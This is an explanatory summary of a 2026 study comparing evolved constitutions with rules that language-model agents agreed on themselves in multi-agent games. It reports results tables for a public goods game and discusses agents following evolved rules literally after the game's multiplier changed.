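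*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules found by a search with rules that agents agreed on themselves. Six agents, run by the language model GPT-OSS-120B, played in two teams of three, and an overseer removed the worst performer at regular intervals. In some runs, the agents had no special rules. In others, they could propose and vote on rules every ten turns. In the rest, they followed a constitution that an evolutionary search had produced beforehand by repeatedly altering and testing candidates.

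One of the three settings was a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so with six players each token returned 0.25 to the agent that gave it and 1.5 to the group as a whole. Agents could also spend tokens to reduce another agent's wealth. The evolved constitution required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend one token punishing anyone who gave less.

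Niranjani and colleagues scored each run on productivity, survival and lack of harm, with a maximum of about 0.60. Evolved rules did best in the public goods game and in a resource-gathering game on a grid. In a trading game, neither kind of rule made a significant difference. The researchers then changed the multiplier in the public goods game but kept the evolved constitution.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents agreed on | Evolved rules |
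|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| **1.0** | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| **0.75** | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With the multiplier at 0.75, each contributed token lost a quarter of its value, yet the agents with evolved rules kept contributing and punishing. They followed the text of their rules even though doing so now defeated the rules' purpose. The deliberating agents could see the new multiplier and wrote their rules to fit it.

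The comparison favours deliberation here partly because nobody repeated the search after the change. A new search might well have dropped the instruction to contribute. The ten runs with evolved rules at each multiplier used the same constitution, so they show how well that constitution worked but don't measure how reliably such a search finds good ones.

Agents that made their own rules were reluctant to punish. Niranjani and colleagues report that none of 30 deliberation runs produced a proposal for costly punishment, although one of the agreed rules they list is a 5% penalty for low contributions. They think a group hesitates to authorise sanctions against its own members, which isn't an obstacle when a search produces the rules. The reluctance could also come from the language model's training, since all the agents ran on the same model. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with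 evolved rules and letting the agents amend them as conditions change. They have not tested this combination, and any literalists among the agents would also vote on the amendments.
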